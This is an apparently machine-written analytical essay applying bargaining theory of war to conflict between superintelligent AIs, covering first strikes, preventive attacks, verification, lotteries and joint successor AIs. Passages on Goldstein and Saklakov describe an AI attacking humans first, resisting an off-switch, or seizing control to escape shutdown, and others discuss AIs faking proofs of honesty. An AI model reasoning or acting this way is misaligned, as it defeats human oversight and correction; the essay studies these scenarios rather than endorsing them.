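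The same reasoning applies to the simpler example in which only B's strength is in doubt. When the costs of war are close to zero, neither side will accept noticeably less than it could win by fighting, so a strong B must get better terms than a weak one. The only way to stop a weak B from claiming those terms is to make the claim lead to war almost every time. In the limit, a strong B therefore always fights, and no procedure can reduce the risk of war below nine in ten.

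Bester and Wärneryd also find that peace is harder to guarantee when the rivals are more likely to be weak, because a strong side expects more from war, and so demands more, when its opponent is likely to be weak. They show that, under a plausible assumption about how strength affects the odds of winning, better information about an opponent makes peace easier to achieve.

All these results assume that one side can start a war alone. Fey and Ramsay note that the conclusions change if war requires both sides to choose it, because each can learn something from the other's willingness to fight. That assumption poorly describes a surprise attack. They also report that their conclusions still hold if the rivals can fight for a while and then return to negotiating a settlement, which is how real wars often end.

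The historical evidence that doubt about strength causes wars is weaker than the mathematics might suggest. If hidden strength often caused wars, leaders should sometimes have taken an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that it was stronger than they had thought. Fearon did not know of a clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that errors of reasoning may explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. But wars between states are expensive enough that small doubts about strength don't cause them, while the same doubts could cause one between rivals that could fight at almost no cost.

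### Experiments with cheap and costly conflict

Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019), in *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, tested in the laboratory whether people settle more often when conflict costs more. They recruited 316 students at the University of Jena to bargain in pairs over 200 units of experimental money. If a pair failed to agree, the weaker player could either give in and receive 10 units while the other kept all 200, or escalate for a 70% chance of taking 80 units from the other. Escalation cost each player 10 units in one version and 58 in another. A further version kept the cost at 10 but cut the chance of winning to 10%.

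The students settled most often when escalation was expensive. The researchers think the threat of a costly fight made both players more careful not to ask for too much.

However, cost discouraged fighting less than it should have. At a cost of 58, the weaker player could expect an average of 8 units from escalating and could have had 10 by giving in. Yet weaker players escalated more than half the time when a lottery decided the result. Miettinen and colleagues suggest that people experience an unequal outcome as a loss and will gamble to reduce that loss. A risk-neutral agent that cared only about its own share would have given in.

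In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), pairs of players bargained in two stages, and one player's odds of winning a fight rose between the stages. That player made the offers, and the other could accept or fight. Wars almost disappeared when the cost of fighting was very high, as long as the first offer was as generous as the rules allowed, but conflict became more likely when the cost was low.

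In both experiments, the players knew the costs and the odds of winning. The results support the idea that costly conflict encourages settlement, but with the odds known, they do not test the prediction that a small doubt about strength becomes enough for war as the costs disappear. The wars in the second experiment happened because the weakening player could not rely on getting a fair offer later.

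## Does cheap war make first strikes and preventive attacks rational?

Rivals that know each other's strength and costs exactly can still go to war if one cannot trust the other to keep a deal. This commitment problem can lead to a pre-emptive war, in which a side attacks to avoid being attacked first, or to a preventive war, in which it attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

### The advantage of striking first

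Fearon compares pre-emptive war to a stand-off between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to hold fire. Fear of retaliation keeps people honest in many repeated dealings, but it doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

To model this, suppose A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it strikes second. A can attack whenever it likes, so it will keep to a deal only if its share x is worth at least p_f − c_A. If B attacks, B wins with probability 1 − p_s, so B will keep to the deal only if A's share is no more than p_s + c_B. A deal therefore enforces itself only if

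p_f − c_A ≤ x ≤ p_s + c_B.

The width of this interval is c_A + c_B − (p_f − p_s). If p_f − p_s exceeds c_A + c_B, no share for A is both large enough to keep A from attacking and small enough to keep B from attacking.

Suppose each side has a 55% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 45% chance if it strikes second, and war costs each of them 1% of the stake. Each will attack unless it holds at least 54%, and no split can give both sides that much. The table shows the outcomes if they agree on an even split and each then chooses whether to keep to it or attack. Each cell gives A's expected share, then B's, in per cent, assuming even odds if both attack at once.

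| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 44, 54 |
| A attacks | 54, 44 | 49, 49 |

A and B each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. They end up with 49% each, although both would have preferred to keep the even split.

If war cost each side 6% of the stakes instead, striking first would be worth only 49%, so the even split would hold. Each side would still want to attack if it thought the other was about to. Fearon doubts that this fear alone would cause a war, since two rivals who both prefer peace should be able to talk and agree not to attack.

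The less two superintelligences would lose by fighting, the smaller the first-strike advantage needed to rule out a self-enforcing deal. If they would together lose two billionths of the stake, no deal is self-enforcing once striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than two billionths.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this decisive for states. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages more often make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals. But those leaders expected war to be very costly, so their earlier restraint is a poor guide to rivals that could fight at almost no cost.

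It is hard to say how large the first-strike advantage would be between superintelligences. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised it. A hidden software flaw favours whoever uses it first, because the victim may have no working system left to respond with. Backups and scattered hardware reduce this advantage. Where defence is stronger than attack, as it probably would be between galaxies, striking first could even lower a side's odds of winning. The bargaining range would then be wider than the combined costs of war.

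### Cheaper attacks and more decisive wars

A first strike might instead save the attacker resources without improving its odds. Suppose the odds are even whoever starts the war, but the attacker loses 1% of the stake and the defender loses 5%. Each side will then keep to any deal that gives it at least 49%, so A's share can be anything from 49% to 51%. If the attacker also lost 5%, the range would be 45% to 55%. Fearon finds that reducing the attacker's losses narrows the range but creates no commitment problem. Both sides will still keep to some deal as long as attacking means losing something.

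New weapons could also make wars more decisive, with more total victories and fewer stalemates. Fearon suggests that this might make war less likely between states that care most about survival. Two risk-neutral superintelligences would ignore the change unless it affected their average payoff from war.

### When one side is about to grow stronger

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the stake yields 1 unit in every period, forever. A demands a share of each period's yield, and B can accept or fight. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A wins with probability p1 if they fight in the first period and with a higher probability, p2, if they fight later. Both sides discount the future by a factor of δ per period, where δ is slightly less than 1. The whole stake is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ), or 100 if δ is 0.99.

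From the second period on, A demands as much as B will concede. That leaves B with exactly what it could get by fighting then:

(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c_B.

A wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it may offer B the whole of the first payout. It cannot offer more than that, and B knows it will not be generous later. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c_B]

to B, while attacking immediately is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c_B. Comparing the two and rearranging, B attacks if

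δp2 − p1 > c_B(1 − δ)².

Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 60%, and δ is 0.99. The left side is 0.594 − 0.5 = 0.094, and (1 − δ)² is 0.0001. Taken literally, the formula means that B will attack unless war costs it 940, more than nine times the value of the whole stake.

However, the formula applies only while A can demand more as B's cost of war, c_B, rises. In this example, A is already demanding everything when c_B reaches 40. Beyond that point, B gets nothing after the first period, so peace is worth at most 1 to it. War is worth the 50 it expects to win minus c_B, so B attacks if c_B is below 49.

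The cost of war deters B so little because B would lose about as much by keeping the peace. If B waits, A will later demand a larger share, since B will accept a smaller one to avoid that cost.

The result changes if war costs each side the same amount, c, and the two sides split what they save by avoiding later war. Peace from the second period on is then worth 40 to B. If B also gets the whole first payout, peace is worth 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6 to B, while war is worth 50 − c, so B attacks only if c is less than 9.4.

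### Why the speed of the change matters

The table shows how much war must cost each side to stop B from attacking, when the whole stake is worth 100 and the costs are equal. In the last column, A's chance of winning still rises from 50% to 60%, but only by one percentage point per period.

| Who gains from later peace | A gains ten points at once | A gains one point per period |
|---|---|---|
| A makes every offer | 49 | 49 |
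| They split the gains equally | 9.4 | 0.49 |
| B makes every offer | 4.7 | 0.25 |

A slow rise in power is much safer than a sudden one, provided that B keeps some of the gains from peace. When the rise is slow, B loses little by waiting one more period, and it would lose more by going to war.

A period here is the time between one deal and the next. Two superintelligences could renegotiate far more often than states can, which would divide steady growth into very small steps. If A gained ten percentage points over a year, a war would cost each side a billionth of the stake, and they split the gains from peace equally, they would need a new deal about every third of a second. Renegotiating this often may be feasible for two AIs on the same planet, but it would not help with a sudden breakthrough or if A could always take all the gains.

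In Fearon's account, a side that is losing ground attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia had never attacked, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which Austria would have had to tolerate. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive war, but nobody could have enforced that promise.

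### Powell's account of the two problems

Powell treats first strikes and preventive war as examples of one mechanism. If A makes an offer instead of attacking, it lets B strike first, and A's probability of winning falls from p_f to p_s. Negotiating therefore shifts power towards B, much as waiting shifts power towards a growing rival.

Powell's general condition compares the size of the shift with what the rivals save by avoiding war. Let V be the value of the whole stake, M_A and M_B what each side could secure by fighting now, and M_A′ what A could secure by fighting next period. Bargaining must break down if

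δM_A′ − M_A > V − (M_A + M_B).

In the example with equal costs, this becomes 0.99(60 − c) − (50 − c) > 2c, which holds when c is less than about 4.7. This threshold is in the bottom row of the table, where B makes every offer. If costs are lower than this, B attacks however the two sides bargain, because even the most generous later deal that A would keep is not enough to deter it. Fearon's threshold is higher because he gives A all the bargaining power.

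If the cost of war is the share of the stake it destroys, B attacks in the same example when that share is below about 8.6%. The threshold would be about 9.1% if both sides were almost perfectly patient. A first-strike advantage of ten percentage points gives the same 9.1% threshold.

Powell adds that rivals may have a separate reason to attack if peace requires both sides to stay armed. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. If staying armed used up 3% of the stake and a war only 2%, the rivals would have less to share in peace than after a war.

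### Paying a rival in advance

A can sometimes prevent the attack by giving up part of its future strength. Fearon notes that when European states gained territory, they were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A rising superintelligence might similarly give its rival some of its new chips or share the discovery that made it stronger.

A could also permanently hand over part of the stake. In the example, it would have to give up a sixth. Even if war cost nothing, B could then expect to keep that sixth and win two fifths of the rest, for a total of half the stake, which is as much as it could expect from fighting immediately. But the sixth must stay safe after A grows stronger. A distant galaxy that B had already settled might be safe enough, but a data centre on Earth probably would not be.

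The transfer may itself change each side's odds of winning a war. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns feared Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Transferring computing hardware raises the same problem, since a superintelligence can use it both to pursue its goals and to fight.

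If each extra chip improves a side's chance of winning only slightly, the rivals can usually trade in small steps. The danger comes when one small concession greatly increases that chance, as ceding a mountain pass might in a land war. Powell calculates that if war destroys a share d of the stake, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee war. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, that threshold is 25 percentage points. If it destroyed only a thousandth, a jump of about a tenth of a percentage point could be enough.

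### Power shifts between humans and AI

Power shifts are a central danger in the war between humanity and AI that Goldstein considers. He expects the AIs' chance of winning to rise over time, because developers can make AI models more capable by using more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, which makes the increase in strength hard to predict. AI systems may also learn to improve themselves, so that each advance speeds up the next. Humans would then have a reason to attack early, and an AI that foresaw this might attack first.

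Some compromises would also shift power. Goldstein argues that allowing AI systems a little self-improvement would make them a little stronger. Accepting an off-switch would weaken them in all later bargaining. He proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. The last column of the earlier table supports this proposal, as long as both sides share the gains from peace.

He also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, and humans and AIs have no earlier war with each other to learn from. The two sides may also reason very differently, and humans may treat their own victory as certain because they think of AIs as tools.

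Only part of this applies to two superintelligences. Neither is likely to dismiss the other as a tool, and both may be good at estimating odds, though they would have no record of earlier wars between superintelligences either. The argument about growth still applies, but because both rivals would be improving, their odds would depend on the difference between their growth rates. If both doubled in strength every month, neither would have a reason to attack early. But if one unexpectedly found a much better way to design chips, the other might have to decide within days whether to attack.

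Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs would struggle to keep a war limited. States often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI may have nothing equivalent to a city or a civilian. Two superintelligences would be more alike, so each could spare the other's chip factories in return for the safety of its own, but this restraint would also lower the costs of war.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a related case, in which humans might shut down a single AI. The AI earns one unit of reward per step and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step. With a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50.3 units. Seizing control removes the shutdown risk and is worth 99 units minus a one-off cost, so the AI does better by seizing control if that cost is below about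 48.7. Saklakov also concludes that if the AI would be no worse off fighting, humans who understand this should shut it down first, and no stable peace exists. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and leaves out bargaining. It resembles the top row of the table, in which a side with a poor future under peace will accept large losses to escape it.

### States that fear a rival's superintelligence

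Much of the writing on AI and preventive war is about what states might do before any of them has a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that some leaders may take preventive action if a rival seems close to a monopoly on power. It notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

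Rivals would find it hard to believe a leading state's promise not to abuse its superintelligence. States usually keep agreements partly because others can punish them later for breaking them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely, would not have to fear punishment. Rivals might be content to let the leading state build a superintelligence if it could guarantee to leave them alone and share the benefits. Without that guarantee, they may prefer to fight while they still have a chance.

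*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. Penalties that look large today could seem trivial to a country whose economy had grown enormously, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it no longer needed to. A government's intentions may also change as its power grows. That second worry would matter less between superintelligences with fixed goals, but Fearon's argument does not depend on it, because in his model B knows exactly what A wants, now and later.

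Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. Other states may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, because preventive war between major powers would be so costly.

Two risk-neutral superintelligences with little to lose by fighting would be harder to reassure. Suppose B thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that A will soon make a breakthrough that raises A's chance of winning a war by ten percentage points. B's expected loss is a ten-thousandth of the stake. That is too little to justify a war between states, but it is 50,000 times the two billionths of the stake that two patient superintelligences might lose by fighting. B's own chance of a breakthrough would offset this expected loss, so B would have no such motive to attack if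 both were equally likely to make one.

Fearon thinks the danger for states is often exaggerated. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that advanced AI is unlikely to make any country safe from nuclear retaliation. An attack on an enemy's whole arsenal would need a huge number of things to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. If missile defences improved, the enemy could smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities instead. He therefore thinks a decisive lead is too unlikely to justify a pre-emptive attack. Other contributors to the volume reply that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could lead them to attack.

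Fearon's reassurance about first strikes is weaker for superintelligences. States fear nuclear retaliation because it would kill their people and destroy their cities, but an AI with backups and spare factories might lose much less. A first strike would still be hard to test in advance. That uncertainty would make a careful human leader hesitate, but a risk-neutral AI would attack if the expected gain was greater than the expected loss.

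### A simulation of rival civilisations

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated pre-emptive attacks between two civilisations in space. In a Hobbesian trap, each side attacks because it fears that the other will. Each civilisation's technology improves along an S-shaped curve. On its turn, a civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack instantly destroys a weaker target within range, and the victim loses 1 unit of value. The attacker incurs a penalty, which the researchers mostly interpret as a moral reluctance to destroy others.

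When attacking was free, a stronger civilisation always attacked one that might overtake it. When attacking cost 0.1, its decision depended on how well it understood its rival. If it assumed the rival acted at random, it attacked more often as it became surer of being overtaken. If it modelled the rival as rational and knew the rival's cost of attacking, it never attacked, because it could see that the rival would have no reason to attack a civilisation that had become weaker.

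That confidence disappeared when each side thought there was a 50% chance that the other could attack at no cost to itself. A civilisation that was fairly sure of being overtaken then attacked in up to about 23% of cases, though the margin of error on this estimate is almost 25 percentage points. The weaker side, which had almost never hidden before, now hid in roughly 30% to 50% of cases.

The civilisations cannot communicate or make deals, so the simulation does not test Fearon's claim that rivals may fight even when they can bargain. An attacker also gains no resources, and the stronger side attacks purely for safety, whereas Fearon's declining side may attack even if it knows it will never be attacked. Two superintelligences that could talk to each other would have ways to avoid war that Kuusela and Roy's civilisations lacked, but they would also have an additional motive for war if they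 wanted the same resource.

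## Could superintelligences settle for less than a war would cost?

There is a simple argument that two sufficiently rational superintelligences would never fight each other. As in Fearon's model, war is wasteful, so rivals that agree on their odds of winning have a reason to divide the stake in proportion to those odds. If they disagree about the odds, at least one of them must be wrong, so they can compare what they know until they differ only in what they want. They can then hand everything over to a joint successor, a single AI that serves both sets of goals but gives more weight to the side that would have done better in a war. They could even skip the arms race, because they could foresee how it would have changed the odds and allow for that in the deal.

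The argument depends on each side being able to believe the other. A could send B its source code to show how it would behave, but B could not tell whether A runs that code. An AI able to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. Each side also has reasons for secrecy. Besides having the usual incentive to bluff, it may lose the use of a hidden weapon by describing it, and even admitting that the weapon exists gives the other side a reason to look for it. A weaker rival might also drag out the talks while it catches up.

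B could respond by promising A a larger share if an inspection confirmed A's claims. That would give A a reason to show its weapons, as long as B could not break the promise and the inspection did not weaken A. But if secrecy keeps the two rivals from agreeing on a division, it may also keep them from agreeing on an inspection. Much depends on how they can check claims and enforce promises, and on how many resources that would take.

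### Inspecting copies

Clifton suggests that AIs could copy themselves and let their rivals examine the copies until each side understood the other's commitments. B could read the code of A's copy, run the copy through thousands of simulated crises, and search for hidden conditions under which A would break a deal.

B would still need to know that the copy matched the AI in charge of A's weapons. A could load the inspected copy onto a new computer that both sides had watched since construction began, then give that computer control of the weapons. B would then have to check only that A had no other weapons, although that might be the hardest part.

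Once each side can trust the other's code, each can make its promises conditional on the other's. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, as in the earlier first-strike example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. One simple such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

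Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can also prove the statement. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates. The programs that Barasz and colleagues describe do not need identical code, and they never cooperate with an opponent that betrays them.

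Programs like these could also prevent first strikes. If each side put its weapons under the control of a program that held fire only when it could prove that the other side's program would also hold fire, neither side would attack. The proof would cover only the weapons the programs controlled.

### Revealing strength without losing it

When each side knows only its own strength and the losses from war are small enough, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, because a weak side can always claim to be strong. This obstacle disappears if the rivals can prove how strong they are.

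Sometimes the ability to prove its chance of winning a war is enough to make a superintelligence reveal it. Suppose A knows only that B's chance is equally likely to be 47%, 48%, 49% or 50%. If B's chance is 50%, B will prove it, since A would otherwise treat B as average. A therefore knows that if B stays silent, its chance is at most 49%, so B will also prove a 49% chance. The same reasoning applies at 48%, so if B still says nothing, its chance must be 47%. Economists call this unravelling.

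Disclosure can fail when the evidence would help the other side. If B's 50% chance of winning depends on a flaw it has found in A's software, showing A the flaw would let A repair it. B would rather reveal only its odds, but it can't prove them without evidence.

Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its strength and hidden technology only after A has committed to a particular agreement. They then settle the dispute by a harmless lottery that gives B the same chance of winning as it would have had in a war, and A may not use what it has learned to harm B.

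With copies, A might not have to learn the secrets. Each side would put a copy of itself into a sealed computer that both had inspected. The copies would examine each other's weapons and plans and work out how a war would probably end. The computer would then send out only what the originals needed for a deal, perhaps just the value of p, and erase the copies. If p was lower than A had expected, though, A would know that B had a hidden advantage and could start searching for it, so the deal would have to take effect before A found it.

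According to Clifton, rivals that can disclose conditionally and make binding commitments always have an equilibrium available that wastes nothing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side has a reason to change its own. If the rivals don't disclose conditionally, it must be because they can't.

But when war costs little, they would spend little on this ability. In the earlier example, where B was either strong or weak, war would cost the two sides a combined 0.1% of the stake, and it broke out 90% of the time. Revealing B's strength would therefore save them 0.09% of the stake on average, so they would spend no more than that on an inspection. If war cost only two billionths of the stake, an inspection would be worth at most that much to them.

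### A lottery in place of a war

If risk-neutral rivals agree on the odds of winning a war, a lottery gives them nothing that a division would not. A lottery becomes useful when they disagree. Suppose A and B each think they have a 60% chance of winning, and war would cost each of them 1% of the stake. Each insists on at least 59% of the stake, so no division satisfies both.

They could instead hold a mock war and give the whole stake to the winner. The mock war might be a detailed simulation, or a real battle confined to 1% of the disputed territory. If both accept that it has the same odds as a real war, each values it at 60% minus a small cost, which is better than 59%. They can therefore agree to it without agreeing on the odds.

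Designing a faithful mock war would be difficult. A simulation would have to include each side's secret weapons, so the rivals would first have to solve the disclosure problem. A small battlefield might favour one side more than a full war would. Because the whole outcome would depend on that 1% of the territory, both sides would also be tempted to use forces that the rules prohibited.

A lottery also needs much stronger enforcement than a division. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost B 1% of the stake. Fighting is then worth 49% of the stake to B on average. Under an even split, B would lose by fighting because it already has 50%. If B loses a coin toss for the whole stake, it gets nothing by keeping its word, so it would gain by fighting. The rivals could prevent this by, for example, giving up control of their weapons before the draw.

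The lottery must also match the odds of war. *Parity Promotes Peace* models two risk-neutral rivals that can agree to flip a fair coin instead of fighting over an indivisible prize. They agree if they are about equally strong, but a much stronger side prefers to fight. If A had a 70% chance of winning and war would cost it 5% of the prize, war would be worth 65% of the prize to A and a fair coin only 50%. A coin that gave A a 70% chance would be worth more to it than war. In the paper's laboratory test, the fair coin reduced conflict even between players of very unequal strength, which the theory does not predict.

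People sometimes accept losing a coin flip even when nobody can make them. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) had 198 students compete in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, if both players accepted the result of a coin flip, the winner got 100 francs, an experimental currency. Otherwise they entered a contest for the prize, in which each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the pair's total spending. In theory, each would spend 25 francs on the contest and come away with 25 on average. Accepting a losing flip paid nothing, so a player who cared only about money should always refuse one.

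The table shows what happened in rounds 5 to 29.

| | Flip imposed | Flip optional and free | Flip optional, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a coin flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds settled without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |

Most players who lost the coin flip accepted the result, and they did so more often when both players had paid for the flip. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying showed a willingness to cooperate. But the fee also deterred most pairs from using the coin, so pairs settled fewer rounds overall.

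The students met the same partner in every round, so a student who accepted losing one flip could hope that the partner would do the same later. A war for control of every reachable galaxy would have no second round, so two superintelligences that cared only about resources would have to assume that the loser of a flip would fight unless something stopped it.

### Building a joint successor

Rivals can enforce a deal most completely if neither remains able to break it. Clifton uses the term "value handshake" for building a successor AI whose goal is to carry out the deal. The rivals would bargain over its design, build it where both could monitor it, and check that it did not secretly favour either side. They would then gradually transfer their computers, factories and weapons to it, and both would shut down.

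Each stage gives the two superintelligences a chance to cheat. If they agree to shut down at the same moment, one might stay on. That would matter less if the successor already controlled enough weapons to defeat either of them. Checking the successor is also difficult because it would probably be at least as complex as they are. An AI faces much the same problem when it tries to improve itself without changing its goals.

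The transfers must not give either side a sudden advantage. In Powell's account of war, a concession becomes dangerous when it shifts the odds by more than roughly the share of the stake that war would destroy. If that share is two billionths and the rivals take turns handing over their forces, going from even odds to no chance of winning would take about 250 million steps. They might be able to hand over the software that controls the weapons in that many steps, but not the factories. Simultaneous transfers could be larger because they would leave the odds unchanged.

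The successor also needs the right goal. One option is to have it maximize a weighted sum of the two sides' values. But A and B are risk-neutral and want the same resource, so if A's share is x and A's weight is w, the sum is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x).

The successor would give everything to A if w was above one half and everything to B if w was below one half. At exactly one half, it would have no preference between divisions, so no choice of weights would make it prefer a 60:40 split. The rivals would have to write the split itself into its instructions, or have it choose at random whose goals to pursue, with a 60% chance of choosing A's.

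Bargaining is also more complicated when the parties have different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017) analysed this case in *Servant of Many Masters*, partly in the hope of helping nations share a powerful AI instead of racing to build their own. They looked for policies that nobody could improve for one party without making another worse off. If the parties have the same beliefs, such a policy maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with fixed weights. If their beliefs differ, the joint AI must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the AI has since observed, which shifts priority over time towards the party whose predictions come true.

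In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Splitting it gives them 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. To do this, the robot can start by giving their utilities equal weight, then make Alice's weight nine times Bob's if it sees a red cake. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights could give both of them an expected 27.

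Alice and Bob are risk-averse, since the second half of the cake is worth only 10 to them. If they were risk-neutral, half the cake would be worth 15, and the bet would raise each one's expected value by 12 instead of 7. Two risk-neutral superintelligences that disagreed about a war would have even more reason to build such a bet into their successor. The mock war works like the bet, because it gives the stake to the side that was right to be confident.

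Critch and Russell assume that each party knows what the other believes and has taken any disagreement into account. They also warn that both parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after the successor has settled the bet. A side that had just lost everything would have little reason to uphold it if it could still fight. The two original parties would therefore do better to shut down before the successor found out which of them was right.

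### Why capable AIs might still fight

Clifton's taxonomy of conflict between rational agents includes both of Fearon's explanations, private information and commitment problems. It adds miscoordination, in which peaceful outcomes are available but the agents fail to settle on the same one, and a few unlikely cases, such as a prize that the agents can neither divide nor assign by lottery. Inspection, conditional disclosure and a joint successor could in principle deal with private information and commitment problems, but Clifton gives several reasons why AIs might not use them in time, or at all.

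Becoming transparent may take time that a rival could use to get ahead. Suppose two AIs both double in strength every month, and one pauses for a week to redesign itself so that the other can inspect it. By the end of the week, its rival is about 17% stronger. If the odds of winning a war match the rivals' relative strength, the pause cuts the first AI's chance from 50% to 46%. They could agree to pause together, but each would need a way to check that the other had really stopped.

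AIs might also learn to destroy data centres long before they can examine another AI's mind, design a complete successor or predict their own future disputes. Clifton expects that such early AIs might not be much better than humans at solving these problems. This is less of a concern for two superintelligences, but their predecessors could already have fought over the same stake.

Some limits on verification may be permanent. A vast civilisation's willingness to fight could depend on so many details that the only way to discover it would be to run resource-intensive simulations of the civilisation's behaviour. A rival might also be unable to tell whether the civilisation had disclosed everything.

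Finally, some preferences leave less to bargain over. Clifton warns that spite could emerge if developers trained AIs to do better than their opponents instead of simply to do well, because an AI can improve its rank by harming the others. Suppose each side counts every unit of the stake that its rival gets as a loss of s units to itself. Working through Fearon's model with these values gives a bargaining range of width

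(c_A + c_B)(1 − s)/(1 + s).

If s is one half, the bargaining range is a third as wide as it would be without spite. The range disappears when s reaches 1, because each side then enjoys the other's losses as much as it dislikes its own.

Making AIs somewhat better at disclosure and commitment would not necessarily make conflict less likely. Clifton points out that an AI whose commitments are more believable may also commit to more threats.

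### Commitments that clash

Even with perfect verification, incompatible commitments could lead to war. Suppose the odds of war are even, and A can bind itself to fight unless it gets just under 0.5 + c_B, the most that B would concede. If B has made no commitment, it will give in, and A will gain almost c_B compared with an even split. If B has already bound itself to accept no less than half, they will fight, and A will lose c_A. When c_A and c_B are equal, binding itself is worth the risk for A if it thinks B is more likely than not to be uncommitted.

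That condition is the same whether war would cost each side a fifth of the stake or a billionth. Lower costs reduce what the rivals lose if they fight, but do not make them less likely to fight. If B reasons as A does, they may go to war even though both know the odds and the costs exactly.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that neither side has private information and that all commitments are believable. Each AI chooses a program to bargain on its behalf. One program might demand everything if it could prove that the other side's program would give in. Otherwise, it would insist on at least half and fight if refused. Before choosing a program, an AI can commit to restrictions on it, such as never accepting less than half. It can also use that time to think or to develop better ways to make commitments.

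Each AI can also choose whether to learn about the other's commitments, and it might prefer not to. If B can see that A has stopped learning about B's commitments, B has less reason to commit early to a high demand, because doing so cannot influence A. But B might also stop learning about A's commitments, and then each could commit without knowing what the other had done.

Clifton's result about conditional disclosure guarantees only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, and the post does not assume that the AIs will reach any equilibrium. Two AIs could each have sensible but mistaken expectations about the other and commit to demands that add up to more than the whole stake.

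Clifton suggests adding fallback procedures. Each AI would commit to trying a second way of bargaining if their first commitments clash, and a third if that fails, before going to war. The AIs' fallbacks would have to be compatible, though, and a lenient fallback could encourage both to demand more at first, since a clash would no longer mean war.

### What a settlement costs

So far a peaceful deal has been free in Fearon's model. In practice, the rivals would have to negotiate it, check each other's claims and make sure that both kept to it. Suppose this costs A a fraction k_A of the stake and B a fraction k_B. A then prefers the deal to war only if x − k_A is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it only if 1 − x − k_B is greater than 1 − p − c_B. A's share must therefore satisfy

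p − c_A + k_A < x < p + c_B − k_B.

If k is the total settlement cost, k_A + k_B, the usable range is c_A + c_B − k wide. If war would cost the two sides a combined 5% of the stake and a settlement would cost them 3%, the range is 2% of the stake wide. If the settlement cost rose to 6%, every possible deal would leave at least one side worse off than war.

A settlement cost also leaves less room for disagreement about the odds. A settlement now requires the rivals' estimates of their own chances of victory to add up to less than 100% + c_A + c_B − k. The rivals might spend more on inspections to bring their estimates closer together, but that would raise k and narrow the range further.

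Some of the students in the coin-flip experiment found that fighting could be cheaper than settling. When the flip cost each player 5 francs, a pair that always used it and accepted the result earned a total of 90 francs a round. Five pairs fought in every round from the fifth to the twenty-ninth, but earned more than 90 because they spent so little on fighting.

Whether a deal is worth making depends on the ratio of k, the cost of settling, to the combined costs of war. When the stake is enormous, war might cost superintelligences only two billionths of it, but many settlement costs shrink as a fraction of the stake in the same way, so they could still have reason to settle. Suppose two patient AIs would lose ten years to a war and one month to negotiating and checking a deal. The settlement costs 1/120 as much as the war, whether they are dividing the use of Earth for 1,000 years or every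 galaxy they can reach.

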